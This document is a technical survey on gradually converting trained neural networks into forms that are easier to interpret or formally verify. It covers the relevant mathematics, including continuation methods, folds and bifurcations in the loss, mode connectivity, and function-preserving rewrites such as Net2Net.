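# Gradually Converting Trained Neural Networks into Forms That Are Easier to Analyse or Verify

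## What it means to convert a trained network into a more analysable one

A neural network computes with millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which training sets automatically. Engineers choose the architecture (the layout of the operations) and the training procedure, but nobody writes down the method that the finished network uses. A network can therefore work very well even though nobody can explain it or vouch for it. One possible remedy is gradual conversion, in which researchers take a trained network, change its architecture in small steps towards a form that is easier to analyse, and retrain it along the way to recover performance. The question is whether a capable but opaque network can be made readable or checkable this way without losing what it learned.

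The *original model* is the trained network before any change. The *target architecture* is the form researchers choose because it is easier to analyse, and the *converted model* is the network that results.

### Two senses of "analysable"

A network can be analysable in the sense that a person can trace its computation, which is what mechanistic interpretability aims for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this approach with behavioural testing, where the tester sees only inputs and outputs. Interpretability researchers often look for a *circuit*, a small set of components and connections that is enough to produce one behaviour.

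The other sense is verification, where a program proves that a property holds for every input in some region. For a classifier, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, consider the ball of all inputs within a distance ε of a known example and look for the minimum, over that ball, of the correct class's score minus a rival's score. If the minimum is above zero for every rival, no perturbation within the ball can change the prediction. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) points out that, for language, such a proof would rule out any synonym-swapping attack that stays inside the ball. Computing the exact minimum is usually infeasible, so verifiers compute a lower bound. If the bound is loose, the verifier can fail to prove a property that holds.

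A network that is easier to verify is not necessarily easier to understand, or vice versa. A tiny network with arbitrary-looking weights may be easy to verify even if a reader can't make sense of it. A circuit diagram can convince researchers that they understand a network without proving anything about its behaviour on inputs they never tried.

Neither kind of analysis is routine for large models. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call verification an open problem. Their example of a competition problem consists of one classifier of handwritten digits, one image, one perturbation size and a time limit. Even a finished proof may not hold for the network as it actually runs, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic and real networks run in finite precision. In interpretability, Lindsey (2026)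 writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has shifted substantially away from its long-term agenda of decomposing networks completely, towards work that could help safety now or within about 18 months.

### The parts of a transformer

Many of the conversions that researchers have tried alter transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text. This running vector is the *residual stream*. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, slightly simplified, each layer adds to it twice:

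h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

At any depth, a transformer's residual stream equals the input's vector plus everything that earlier components have added. This is much of the reason people think they can trace a transformer's computation.

*Attention* moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a query, a key and a value from the stream at every position. The score that position t gives to position t′ depends on the dot product of t's query with the key at t′. A function called softmax turns t's scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head's output at t is the weighted sum of the values.

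The *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) takes the vector h at each position separately and computes W₂ φ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. The W's are weight matrices, the b's are constant vectors, and φ is the *activation function*, a nonlinear function applied to each number individually. A simple example is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The outputs of φ are the MLP's *neurons*.

*Normalization* rescales the stream before other components use it. The common version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies by learned constants and adds other learned constants. Barez and colleagues leave it out of their equations because for any one fixed input it amounts to little more than a rescaling, though the scale varies across inputs. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible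 next token (the *logits*), and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

### What gets in the way

Normalization makes a network harder to analyse and verify. It divides by a standard deviation that depends on the whole vector. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains that each component therefore affects almost every later one through the shared scale. Anyone who wants to credit an output to one attention head has to separate out these effects first, and a verifier has to bound a division in which the numerator and denominator both vary with the input.

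Activation functions also make a network harder to analyse, because a neuron's behaviour depends on which side of the function's bend its input falls. Without them, a stack of MLP layers would multiply out to a single matrix. Verifiers handle this with bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, a lower and an upper limit for each neuron's input over the whole region. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) sets out the three cases for ReLU. If the lower limit is above zero, the neuron passes its input through unchanged. If the upper limit is zero or less, the neuron outputs zero. Otherwise the neuron is *unstable*, meaning it may be on for some inputs in the region and off for others. The verifier may then have to split the problem in two, with the neuron on in one half and off in the other, as *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026)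 describes. Thirty unstable neurons could in principle produce 2³⁰ cases, about a billion. Good verifiers settle most branches early, but the general problem is NP-complete, as *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every network.

Density also makes a network hard to analyse. A neuron with thousands of nonzero incoming weights has thousands of candidate causes, and an attention head that spreads its weight over the whole text is no easier to follow. Shi, Zhang and their co-authors identify two features of attention that make verification difficult. Attention multiplies quantities that both vary with the input, which a plain feed-forward network never does, and it makes every output position depend on every input position.

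The last obstacle, *superposition*, is mainly a problem for human readers. A network is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is a property of the input such as "is written in French". Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. One number, h = f₁ − f₂, stores two on/off features, each present independently with probability p. ReLU(h) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂, except when both features are present, which happens with probability p². At p = 0.01, this readout recovers about 99% of each feature's variance, whereas the best linear readout recovers half, however rare the features are.

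*Polysemanticity*, where a single neuron responds to several unrelated things, is easy to confuse with superposition but can occur without it. For example, if two features are at right angles to each other but rotated by 45 degrees relative to two neurons, both neurons respond to both features.

Researchers disagree about how much superposition real language models contain. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which demonstrated the effect in small ReLU networks, cautioned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, now argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic polysemantic neurons, and estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) in one 32-billion-parameter model have one main job. Other results support this view. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning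 to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those researchers extract with separate tools.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) presents neurons as sparse units of computation, but its sparsity figures come from a single model, in which using only about 8% of the neurons on each token raised the loss by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% increase. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons per token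 rose about twentyfold. The two papers' findings seem compatible, since each neuron could have a clear function while any one prediction uses far too many neurons for a person to follow. If so, there is less reason for conversion to untangle individual neurons and more reason for it to reduce the number that each prediction uses.

### Measuring what a conversion costs

Language models train on *cross-entropy loss*, which is the average of −ln p over the tokens of a real text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Because the logarithm is natural, the loss is measured in *nats*. *Perplexity* is e raised to the loss, and is in effect the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among.

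Baroni and colleagues removed normalization from GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its loss was then about 0.03 nats higher than that of a copy that kept normalization and had the same amount of extra training. This difference raises perplexity by about 3% (e^0.03 ≈ 1.03), for example from 12 to about 12.4. The average increase is small, but the increase could be large on a few inputs.

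Two models can also have the same loss but make different predictions. Suppose the original model assigns the next token probabilities of 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.1 for C, and the converted model assigns 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If A comes next, both have a loss of 0.69 nats. The *KL divergence* measures the difference between their predictions. It is the sum, over all possible tokens, of p ln(p/q), where p is the original model's probability and q is the converted model's. Here it is about 0.42 nats, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

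### Four things gradual conversion is not

Converting a trained network gradually can preserve more of its accuracy than replacing every hard-to-analyse part at once and retraining. Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Network of Theseus (Like the ship)*. They replaced the convolutions (filters that slide across the image) in ResNet-18, an image classifier with 69.66% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark, with plain linear layers. When all the new layers started from scratch and were trained only on the task, accuracy reached 40.01%. It reached 62.12% in the same number of training steps when they replaced one layer at a time and trained the new layers to match the original model's internal activations before a final round of training on the task.

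Most of the 22-point gain seems to come from matching activations, with about four points from the gradual schedule. A third variant, which replaced all the layers at once but still matched activations, reached 57.98%. Gradual conversion matters far more in other cases. Baroni and colleagues report that removing all of GPT-2's normalization at once broke the model beyond repair.

*Distillation* means training one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs or internal activations of another (the teacher), typically by minimizing the KL divergence between their predictions. The student usually starts from random weights and learns about the teacher only through the training targets. Gradual conversion often uses distillation (the activation matching above is an example under this broad definition), but at each step much of the original trained network remains in place.

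Researchers can also leave the network unchanged and fit an explanatory model beside it. The best-known kind, the sparse autoencoder, approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The network loses no capability, but any explanation describes an approximation of it. The distinction from conversion is not always clear, because a fitted model can also replace the network. *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate* (2026) describes fitting a logic circuit to every block of a pretrained attention network and then running the circuits in place of the network.

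Finally, one could train a readable model from the start. Barez and colleagues describe transformers trained with most weights forced to exactly zero, which gives much smaller circuits. These models perform worse than ordinary ones of the same size, need substantially more compute to train, and remain hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Conversion is appealing because it starts with a network that is already capable.

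### Three conditions for success

A conversion can work only if the target architecture contains a good solution. In the two-feature example, replacing the ReLU readout with a linear one at the same width would lose half of each feature's variance, and converting more slowly or training longer would not recover it. Avoiding this loss would require widening the layer or choosing another target.

Training must also be able to reach the solution. Subramaniam and colleagues regard this as the harder part, and the results from their linear-layer network support that view. The network reached 62.12% accuracy, whereas they cite 51.5% for earlier researchers' heavy direct training of such networks, so direct training had evidently missed a better solution. It is unclear whether the remaining gap to 69.66% reflects a limit of the architecture or a failure to find a better solution. They suspect the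 architecture's capacity is the limit, though larger linear layers were still improving the result.

The third condition is that the converted model computes what the original did, which a good task score does not establish. When Subramaniam and colleagues repeated the ResNet-18 conversion with an *untrained* original, they got 60.85% accuracy, nearly as good as before. An untrained network has learned nothing that the conversion could preserve, so most of that accuracy must have come from the final training on the task.

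*Function preservation* means that the original and converted models produce close outputs, on a stated set of inputs and by a stated measure. *Mechanism preservation* means that they reach those outputs by the same internal computation. The first does not imply the second. This may not matter to people who plan to deploy the converted model, since they will be analysing the model they run, but it should matter a good deal to people who want to learn about the original. Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using their converted models as stand-ins for the originals, because the internals are similar but not identical.

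Verification sets an even higher standard for conversion. The logic circuits fitted to an attention network, for instance, match its layers on the features that the data reach, but the region to be verified usually includes inputs that appear in no dataset. To apply a proof about the converted model to the original, one would have to bound the difference between the two over the entire region, which is itself a verification problem involving the original model.

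## The mathematics of following a solution as the problem changes

The route training takes partly determines whether it can reach a good solution in the target architecture. *Continuation methods*, also called homotopy methods, start from a solved problem, change it slightly, adjust the solution to fit, and repeat until they reach the problem of interest. *Principled Curriculum Learning using Parameter Continuation Methods* (Pathak and Paffenroth, 2025) traces the use of such deformations on nonlinear equations back to 1934. The theory gives conditions under which a solution persists after a small change in the problem, and describes what happens when it doesn't.

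### When a path exists

Let θ denote all the network's weights and λ the *continuation parameter*, a number that moves from 0 (the original problem) to 1 (the target problem). Each value of λ has its own loss, L(θ, λ). The simplest choice blends the original loss L₀ with the target loss L₁, as L(θ, λ) = (1 − λ)L₀(θ) + λL₁(θ). λ can also appear in the network itself, for example as a factor of 1 − λ on a component that researchers want to remove.

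At a minimum, the gradient with respect to the weights is zero:

H(θ, λ) = ∇L(θ, λ) = 0

With n weights, this is n equations in n + 1 unknowns, so we expect the solutions to form curves rather than isolated points. Maxima and saddle points (where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others) satisfy the same equation, so the points on a solution curve are not necessarily minima.

The *implicit function theorem* gives conditions under which such a curve exists. Suppose H has continuous derivatives, some point (θ̄, λ̄) solves H = 0, and the matrix ∂H/∂θ is invertible there. Then for every λ close enough to λ̄ there is exactly one solution θ(λ) near θ̄, and it varies smoothly with λ. The matrix ∂H/∂θ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions, and it is invertible when none of them is zero.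 A path that starts at a minimum therefore remains a path of minima as long as the smallest eigenvalue remains positive.

The guarantee is only local. *Identity-Paired Progressive Depth Training* (Hadjidimoulas, Patel and Kyrillidis, 2026) proves a theorem of this kind for quantum circuits that grow during training. If the starting minimum has curvature at least μ in every direction, there is a unique smooth path from it up to some λ_max, which could be well short of 1.

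Since H stays at zero all along the path, its total derivative with respect to λ is zero too:

(∂H/∂θ)(dθ/dλ) + ∂H/∂λ = 0

Solving for the velocity of the weights gives the *Davidenko equation*:

dθ/dλ = −(∂H/∂θ)⁻¹ ∂H/∂λ

The term ∂H/∂λ is the rate at which the gradient changes with λ when the weights are held fixed. The inverse Hessian converts this rate into the movement of the minimum, which is large in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

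This also bounds how fast the minimum can move as λ changes. If every eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least μ, the inverse Hessian stretches a vector by a factor of at most 1/μ. If ∂H/∂λ also has length at most B, the minimum moves at a rate of at most B/μ, so a step of size Δλ displaces it by at most BΔλ/μ. If retraining can recover from a displacement of up to r, any step up to μr/B is safe.

The recoverable distance r also depends on curvature. Suppose the Hessian changes by at most M per unit of distance. Then the curvature is at least μ/2 everywhere within μ/(2M) of the minimum, and gradient descent with a small enough learning rate converges from anywhere in that ball. Substituting this distance for r gives a safe step of μ²/(2BM). Halving the curvature μ cuts the safe step to a quarter, so a fixed schedule that was slow enough at the start of a conversion may be much too fast later.

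### Tracking the path in steps

Numerical analysts usually follow a path with a *predictor-corrector* method. From a solution θₖ at λₖ, one round goes as follows:

1. Choose a step Δλ and set λₖ₊₁ = λₖ + Δλ.
2. Predict the new solution. The Davidenko equation gives the guess θₖ + Δλ · dθ/dλ. A cheaper guess continues the straight line through the last two solutions (the secant), and the cheapest is θₖ itself.
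3. Hold λ at its new value and correct the guess, by Newton's method or by ordinary training, until the gradient is close to zero.
4. If the correction was quick, try a larger step next time. If it failed or ended up far from the guess, go back to θₖ and take a smaller step.

The Hessian of a network with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries, too many to compute in practice, so ordinary training serves as the corrector. Pathak (2018), in *Parameter Continuation with Secant Approximation for Deep Neural Networks*, used the secant as the predictor because it needs only two saved sets of weights. A gradual conversion that changes the architecture slightly and then retrains uses the same method with the simplest predictor, which leaves the weights unchanged.

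### A minimum that disappears

A loss with a single weight is enough to show how the method works and how it breaks:

L(θ, λ) = θ⁴/4 − θ²/2 + λθ

At λ = 0, this function has two equally good minima, at θ = 1 and θ = −1, and a maximum at θ = 0. Raising λ tilts the curve and makes the right-hand minimum shallower. The stationarity condition is H = θ³ − θ + λ = 0, the Hessian is the single number 3θ² − 1, and ∂H/∂λ = 1. The Davidenko equation is then dθ/dλ = −1/(3θ² − 1).

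Start from θ = 1 and take a step of Δλ = 0.1. The velocity there is −1/2, so the predictor gives θ = 0.95. One Newton correction moves this to 0.9457, and the true minimum is at about 0.9456. Further steps give the following:

| λ | Position of the minimum | Curvature | Speed of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.946 | 1.68 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 0.879 | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 0.786 | 0.86 | 1.17 |
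| 0.38 | 0.630 | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 0.385 | 0.577 | 0 | infinite |

The curvature reaches zero at θ = 1/√3 ≈ 0.577, where λ = 2/(3√3) ≈ 0.385. At this point, called a *fold*, the minimum merges with the maximum that started at θ = 0, and both disappear. For any larger λ there is no stationary point with θ > 0, so whatever the step size, gradient descent moves to the other minimum, which is at θ ≈ −1.155 when λ is at the fold.

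The loss drops from about 0.083 to −0.667 during the fall, so someone watching only the loss would see an improvement, although the weight has jumped to a solution unrelated to the one it was following. Lowering λ again doesn't undo the jump, because the left-hand minimum still exists at every λ on the way back and the weight follows it to −1 instead of returning to 1. After falling through a fold, a conversion would have to restore weights saved before the fold rather than just reverse the schedule.

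The shrinking curvature and the larger weight movement with each equal step give some warning. The fall can also be slow. At λ = 0.4 the gradient at θ = 0.577 is only about 0.015, so anyone who stops training when gradients become small could mistake this stretch for a minimum.

A path can also split, at a *bifurcation*. The loss θ⁴/4 + (½ − λ)θ²/2 has a single minimum at θ = 0 until λ = ½. After that, θ = 0 is a local maximum with minima at θ = ±√(λ − ½), and small random disturbances determine which minimum training follows. Two neurons could similarly stay identical up to some λ and then specialise in one of two mirror-image ways. That split is harmless because both resulting networks compute the same function, but other bifurcations can lead to different functions.

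### Going round the fold

The curve of solutions doesn't end at a fold. It turns back, so that λ can no longer serve as its coordinate. *Pseudo-arclength continuation*, which Pathak and Paffenroth credit to Keller in 1978, uses distance along the curve, s, as the coordinate instead. Both θ and λ become functions of s. The predictor moves a distance Δs along the tangent (θ̇, λ̇) to a guess (θ_p, λ_p). The corrector then solves H = 0 together with one extra equation:

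θ̇ · (θ − θ_p) + λ̇(λ − λ_p) = 0

This keeps the correction in the plane perpendicular to the tangent and lets λ adjust along with the weights. At an ordinary fold, the matrix of the enlarged system is still invertible, so the method can continue past it.

In the quartic example, the whole curve is λ = θ − θ³. As θ falls from 1, λ rises to 0.385, falls through 0 to −0.385 at θ = −0.577, then rises to 1 at θ ≈ −1.325. Between the two folds, where λ is falling, the curvature is negative, so the method follows a maximum. In a network with many weights, it would typically follow a saddle with one downhill direction.

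That makes pseudo-arclength continuation much less attractive for conversion than it first appears. Reversing λ means putting back parts of the old architecture that the conversion had removed. The networks on the returning stretch aren't minima, so ordinary training tends to move away from them. In this example, the long detour also ends where gradient descent would have arrived anyway after passing the fold.

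Pathak and Paffenroth adapted the method to networks by training with Adam, a standard optimiser, and penalising moves out of the perpendicular plane. But lowering a loss is a different task from solving H = 0, and the two can conflict on a saddle branch. Their result tables list final losses and accuracies, which don't show whether any run got around a fold.

### What "probability one" guarantees

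Some homotopy theorems do promise a path all the way to λ = 1. Chow, Mallet-Paret and Yorke proved the classic results in 1978, and Allgower and Georg's 1990 textbook gives a standard account. The trick is to build a random vector a into the problem, for instance with

H(θ, λ) = (1 − λ)(θ − a) + λ∇L(θ)

At λ = 0 the only solution is θ = a. Suppose H is twice continuously differentiable and its Jacobian with respect to θ, λ and a has full rank wherever H = 0. Then, with probability one over the choice of a, the solutions with λ < 1 form smooth curves that never cross or branch. If the curve starting at a stays bounded, it must reach λ = 1, because it can't stop between λ = 0 and λ = 1 and there is no second solution at λ = 0 where it could end.

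Randomness rules out bifurcations but still allows folds, so a tracker must be able to decrease λ as well as increase it. The endpoint is a stationary point of L, possibly a saddle. The argument only works if the starting problem has one solution, whereas a trained network's loss has many stationary points. In the quartic example, there are three stationary points at λ = 0, and the curve that starts at θ = 1 returns to λ = 0 at θ = 0 without getting near λ = 1.

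For polynomial equations, using complex numbers makes it possible to find every solution. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) uses the homotopy γ(1 − t)G + tF, where F is the system to solve, G is a similar system with known solutions, and γ is a random complex number. With probability one, every solution path stays smooth for t between 0 and 1, and tracking all the paths finds every solution of F. The method suits small exact problems, such as the paper's task of finding all the critical points of a distance-minimisation problem, but the number of possible solutions can grow exponentially with the number of equations (the standard bound for m cubic equations is 3ᵐ).

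Complex paths wouldn't help with a conversion in any case. If λ takes complex values to go around the fold in the quartic, the solution from θ = 1 continues smoothly to λ = 1, but it ends at θ = 0.662 ± 0.562i, which is no use in a network with real-valued weights.

### Where large networks break the assumptions

Networks have redundant parameters, so their Hessians are usually singular. For example, if a single neuron computes a · ReLU(bx), doubling a and halving b leaves its output unchanged. Each minimum therefore lies on a curve of equally good minima, and the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue along that curve. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) point out in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* that the same rescaling works between whole layers. A zero eigenvalue means μ = 0, so the bound B/μ is infinite and the Davidenko equation has no unique solution.

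One repair is to replace the inverse with a *pseudo-inverse*, which gives the smallest movement that satisfies the equation. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Sharp Interface Solution by Homotopy Dynamics*, did this for networks that solve differential equations. Their continuation parameter was the width of a sharp transition in the solution, which they reduced from 0.1 to 0.01. Training directly at the final width gave a relative error of 82%, compared with 0.8% for the network that followed the path. The pseudo-inverse is practical only for small networks, so for large ones they propose adding a loss term that penalises departures from the path equation.

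ReLU causes a separate problem. Draxler and colleagues note that the loss of a ReLU network is continuous in the weights but its gradient is not. Where the gradient jumps, the loss has a kink, the implicit function theorem doesn't apply, and the path can have a corner. A minimum can also lie exactly on a kink, as it does for |θ|, whose gradient is never zero.

Training is also noisy because each update estimates the gradient from a small batch of data, and this noise can push the weights out of a minimum that still exists. In the quartic, the barrier between the right-hand minimum and the other side is 0.25 high at λ = 0 but only about 0.025 at λ = 0.3, well before the fold. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measured such escapes in a model with two minima at the same setting of a control parameter. The logarithm of the escape time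 rose linearly with batch size divided by learning rate (R² = 0.991). A slower schedule may therefore not always be safer, since it gives the noise more time to push the weights over a low barrier. A smaller learning rate or a larger batch near a suspected fold would be the more natural precaution.

A penalty on distance from the previous weights deals with the flat directions. Instead of minimising the new loss alone, each step minimises

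L(θ, λₖ₊₁) + (ρ/2)‖θ − θₖ‖²

The penalty adds ρ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian. If the most negative curvature nearby is −m, any ρ larger than m makes the penalised problem strictly convex in that neighbourhood, so it has at most one minimum there. When equivalent solutions form a curve, the penalty selects one close to the old weights. For a small step from a stationary point, the weights move by at most BΔλ/(ρ − m), which is finite even when the original curvature is zero.

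The penalty can't create a path where none exists. At λ = 0.384 the right-hand minimum of the quartic is at θ = 0.6. Stepping to λ = 0.4 goes past the fold, and with ρ = 2 the penalised minimum is at 0.592, so the weight barely moves. But 0.592 isn't a minimum of the loss itself, and repeating the step still takes the weight down to −1.16. The weight now gets there gradually instead of in one jump, which at least gives researchers time to notice. The penalty also measures distance between weights rather than between behaviours, and two rescaled copies of a network can have very different weights while computing the same function.

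### Homotopy as a way to train

Researchers have mostly used these methods to train networks from scratch. In *A homotopy training algorithm for fully connected neural networks*, Chen and Hao (2019) grew a small network into a larger one by blending their outputs, y₁ and y₂, as (1 − t)y₁ + ty₂ and raising t from 0 to 1. The larger network can begin as an exact copy of the smaller one, with its new weights set to zero.

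They applied this to the final, fully connected part of VGG image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. The error rate of VGG13 fell from 5.82% with ordinary training to 5.14%, and the three other VGG models improved by 0.43 to 0.81 percentage points. In a smaller experiment, fitting a sine function of one variable, the test loss fell from 0.078 to 0.005.

It is doubtful how much of this comes from following a path. In the sine experiment the step was Δt = 0.5, so training stopped at only one intermediate point between the small network and the large one. Chen and Hao's proof that a solution path exists covers only convex losses, and the losses of these networks are not convex. Growing the network could simply have supplied a good starting point for training the large one.

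Pathak and Paffenroth changed the activation function instead. Their *activation homotopy* is h(z) = (1 − λ)z + λφ(z), where φ is ReLU or a sigmoid, so the network is linear at λ = 0 and has its usual nonlinearity at λ = 1. Pathak explains in an earlier thesis that the linear network is a convenient start because a linear autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it) learns almost the same thing as principal component analysis, which has a direct solution. Pathak and Paffenroth also tried a homotopy that changed the brightness of the images.

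The experiments were tiny, using handwritten digits shrunk to 6 × 6 pixels. On a one-layer ReLU classifier, accuracy was 78% with standard training, 81.4% when λ increased in plain steps, and 83.4% with pseudo-arclength continuation. The brightness homotopy with pseudo-arclength continuation did worse than standard training, at 77.2%. Test loss fell by about 5% for the ReLU autoencoder and 13% for the sigmoid autoencoder. The tables give no spread over repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how reliable the smaller differences are.

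Both methods move from an easy problem to a hard one, and only the final solution matters. If training jumps at a fold to a solution with lower loss, the jump is an improvement. Conversion, however, starts with a capable model and moves towards a more constrained one, so a jump to an unrelated solution may lose the capabilities that conversion was meant to preserve.

Growing a model also offers a guarantee that conversion often lacks. When the larger model can reproduce everything the smaller one does, the best achievable loss can't get worse. Hadjidimoulas and colleagues use this property to prove that the best energy (their equivalent of the loss) never rises as their circuits deepen. When the target architecture can represent only some of what the original can, its best achievable loss can't be lower than the original's and may be higher, so the loss may have to rise even along a perfect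 path.

Other work tracks solutions without relying on the smooth theory. *HomOpt* (Abraham, Maduranga and colleagues, 2023) follows a minimum from one approximate model of a tuning problem to the next as new data arrive. The paper notes that the guarantee of a smooth path requires analytic functions (functions that equal their own power series), and it uses an optimiser that needs no derivatives. Most conversions of real networks similarly use the procedure without its guarantees.

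### Do low-loss paths exist at all?

The quartic might be misleading, because a single weight has no way around a barrier. A network with millions of weights may have other routes. Research on *mode connectivity*, the existence of low-loss paths between separately trained networks, suggests that it usually does.

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of networks from different random starts and looked for a path between their weights. They fixed the two ends, put one adjustable point between them, and trained that point to minimise the average loss at random positions along the path. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, test error reached 90% on the straight line between the two networks, the same as random guessing. It peaked at 7.01% on a smooth curve, about the same as at the ends, and at 7.28% on a path of two straight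 segments.

The result extended less cleanly to a recurrent language model. Its perplexity was about 79 at the ends and peaked at 84 on the curve, compared with 616 on the straight line.

Draxler and colleagues independently found such paths with a method from molecular physics. They placed a chain of intermediate networks between two trained ones and adjusted each to reduce its loss, moving it only perpendicular to the chain, so that the chain settled into a low-loss path. For the deep image classifiers, test error along the paths rose by at most about 0.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on the harder CIFAR-100. Barriers were higher in small networks. For example, error on CIFAR-10 rose from 21.4% to 23.6% for a one-layer network with 12 channels. Training loss was not always flat even for the deep networks, and for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 it rose from 0.043 to 0.298.

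Their explanation is spare capacity. For example, a network with two hidden neurons can compute XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). Swapping the neurons gives an equally good network, but every path between the two versions passes through networks that misclassify some input. Adding a third neuron makes an error-free path possible. The third neuron replaces the first while the first changes to compute the second's function. The second then changes to compute the first's original function, so the third is no longer needed. If this is right, a conversion would benefit from keeping some extra width until the difficult changes are over, and a target architecture with no spare capacity would be the hardest to reach.

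Later work has extended the evidence to more architectures. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) found low-loss paths in nine families of image classifiers, including between networks trained with different settings. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) applied the same method to small models that add numbers modulo 97, and accuracy stayed above 99.85% along the path. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) trained transformers on about 983 million tokens each and found that adding a single bend to the path between two models greatly lowered the loss barrier. It also proved that in narrow networks the set of zero-loss solutions can split into separate pieces, and that different optimisers can reach different pieces. Low-loss paths are therefore common, but they depend on width, and a small model may not have them.

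Straight low-loss paths between networks are rarer than curved ones. A straight path is usually judged by its *loss barrier*, which *BUMP* (2026) defines as the highest loss on the line between two networks minus the average loss of the two networks. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), low barriers on straight lines commonly appear when the networks' neurons have been reordered to match, since neurons that do the same job usually sit in different positions in separately trained networks. For transformers, *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) considers a wider class of rearrangements that also leave each model's function unchanged.

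The other situation is when networks share the start of their training. *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022) summarises a 2020 finding by Frankle and colleagues that networks which share their first epochs (passes through the data) are joined by a straight low-loss line after training. This is encouraging for conversion, because a converted model inherits its weights from the original. It would be surprising if a small alteration and brief retraining moved the network further away than the rest of training did.

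However, a network's predictions can change along a low-loss path. Draxler and colleagues found that, for the deep networks, the images misclassified at two minima overlapped by at most 70%, so predictions must change along any path between them. Garipov and colleagues found that averaging the predictions of a network at one end of a path with those of a network 40% of the way along it worked as well as averaging those of two independently trained networks. They also describe a trivial path on which accuracy never falls below that of the worse end. This path shrinks one network's weights almost to zero, then grows the other's from there. In suitable ReLU networks, this only scales the outputs, so each network's predicted classes stay the same, although the training loss rises a lot. These results don't show whether networks joined by a path share an internal mechanism.

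### From one architecture to two

All of these paths join networks of the same architecture, so their weights are points in one space and every point between them is also a runnable network. A transformer with softmax attention and a recurrent network have different lists of weights, so no such line connects them. Researchers have to construct a larger family that contains both, for example by blending the outputs of an old component and its replacement. Mode connectivity does not predict the loss of the hybrids in the middle of that family, which belong to neither architecture.

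Sometimes the target is a special case of the original. For example, a sparse network is a dense network with many weights at exactly zero. The target networks then occupy a thin slice of the original's weight space, and that slice might not contain a low-loss network. If it does, the results above make it plausible that a path leads to that network, but they can't show that such a network exists. The path-finding methods also start with both endpoints trained, whereas a conversion starts with only the original network and has to find the target.

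The evidence suggests that the quartic somewhat overstates the risk of losing a solution in large networks. Its minimum was an isolated point that could vanish all at once. If low-loss solutions instead form a large connected region, a gradual change in the problem would first bend and shrink that region, and the weights could often move to stay within it. Folds would then be most likely late in a conversion, when the target's constraints have used up most of the spare capacity.

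## Building a path between two architectures

A path between two architectures needs a family of networks that runs from the original model to the target architecture. These families differ in whether the first network computes exactly the same function as the original, and in where along the path the network's behaviour can change abruptly.

### Exact rewrites

Some changes of architecture leave the function untouched. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, widen a layer by copying neurons. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

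h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂), y = 3h₁ + 4h₂

To add a third neuron, give h₃ the same incoming weights as h₂ and share h₂'s outgoing weight between them:

y = 3h₁ + 2h₂ + 2h₃

Since h₃ equals h₂ on every input, the output can't change. At x = (2, 1), for example, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = h₃ = 4, and both networks output 19.

During training, the two copies receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and the extra neuron adds nothing. Chen and colleagues add a little noise to the copy, so the new network only approximately matches the original at the start. Splitting the outgoing weight of 4 unevenly, into 1 and 3, would also work and would keep the match exact. The gradient on a neuron's incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weight, so the copies would become different as they train.

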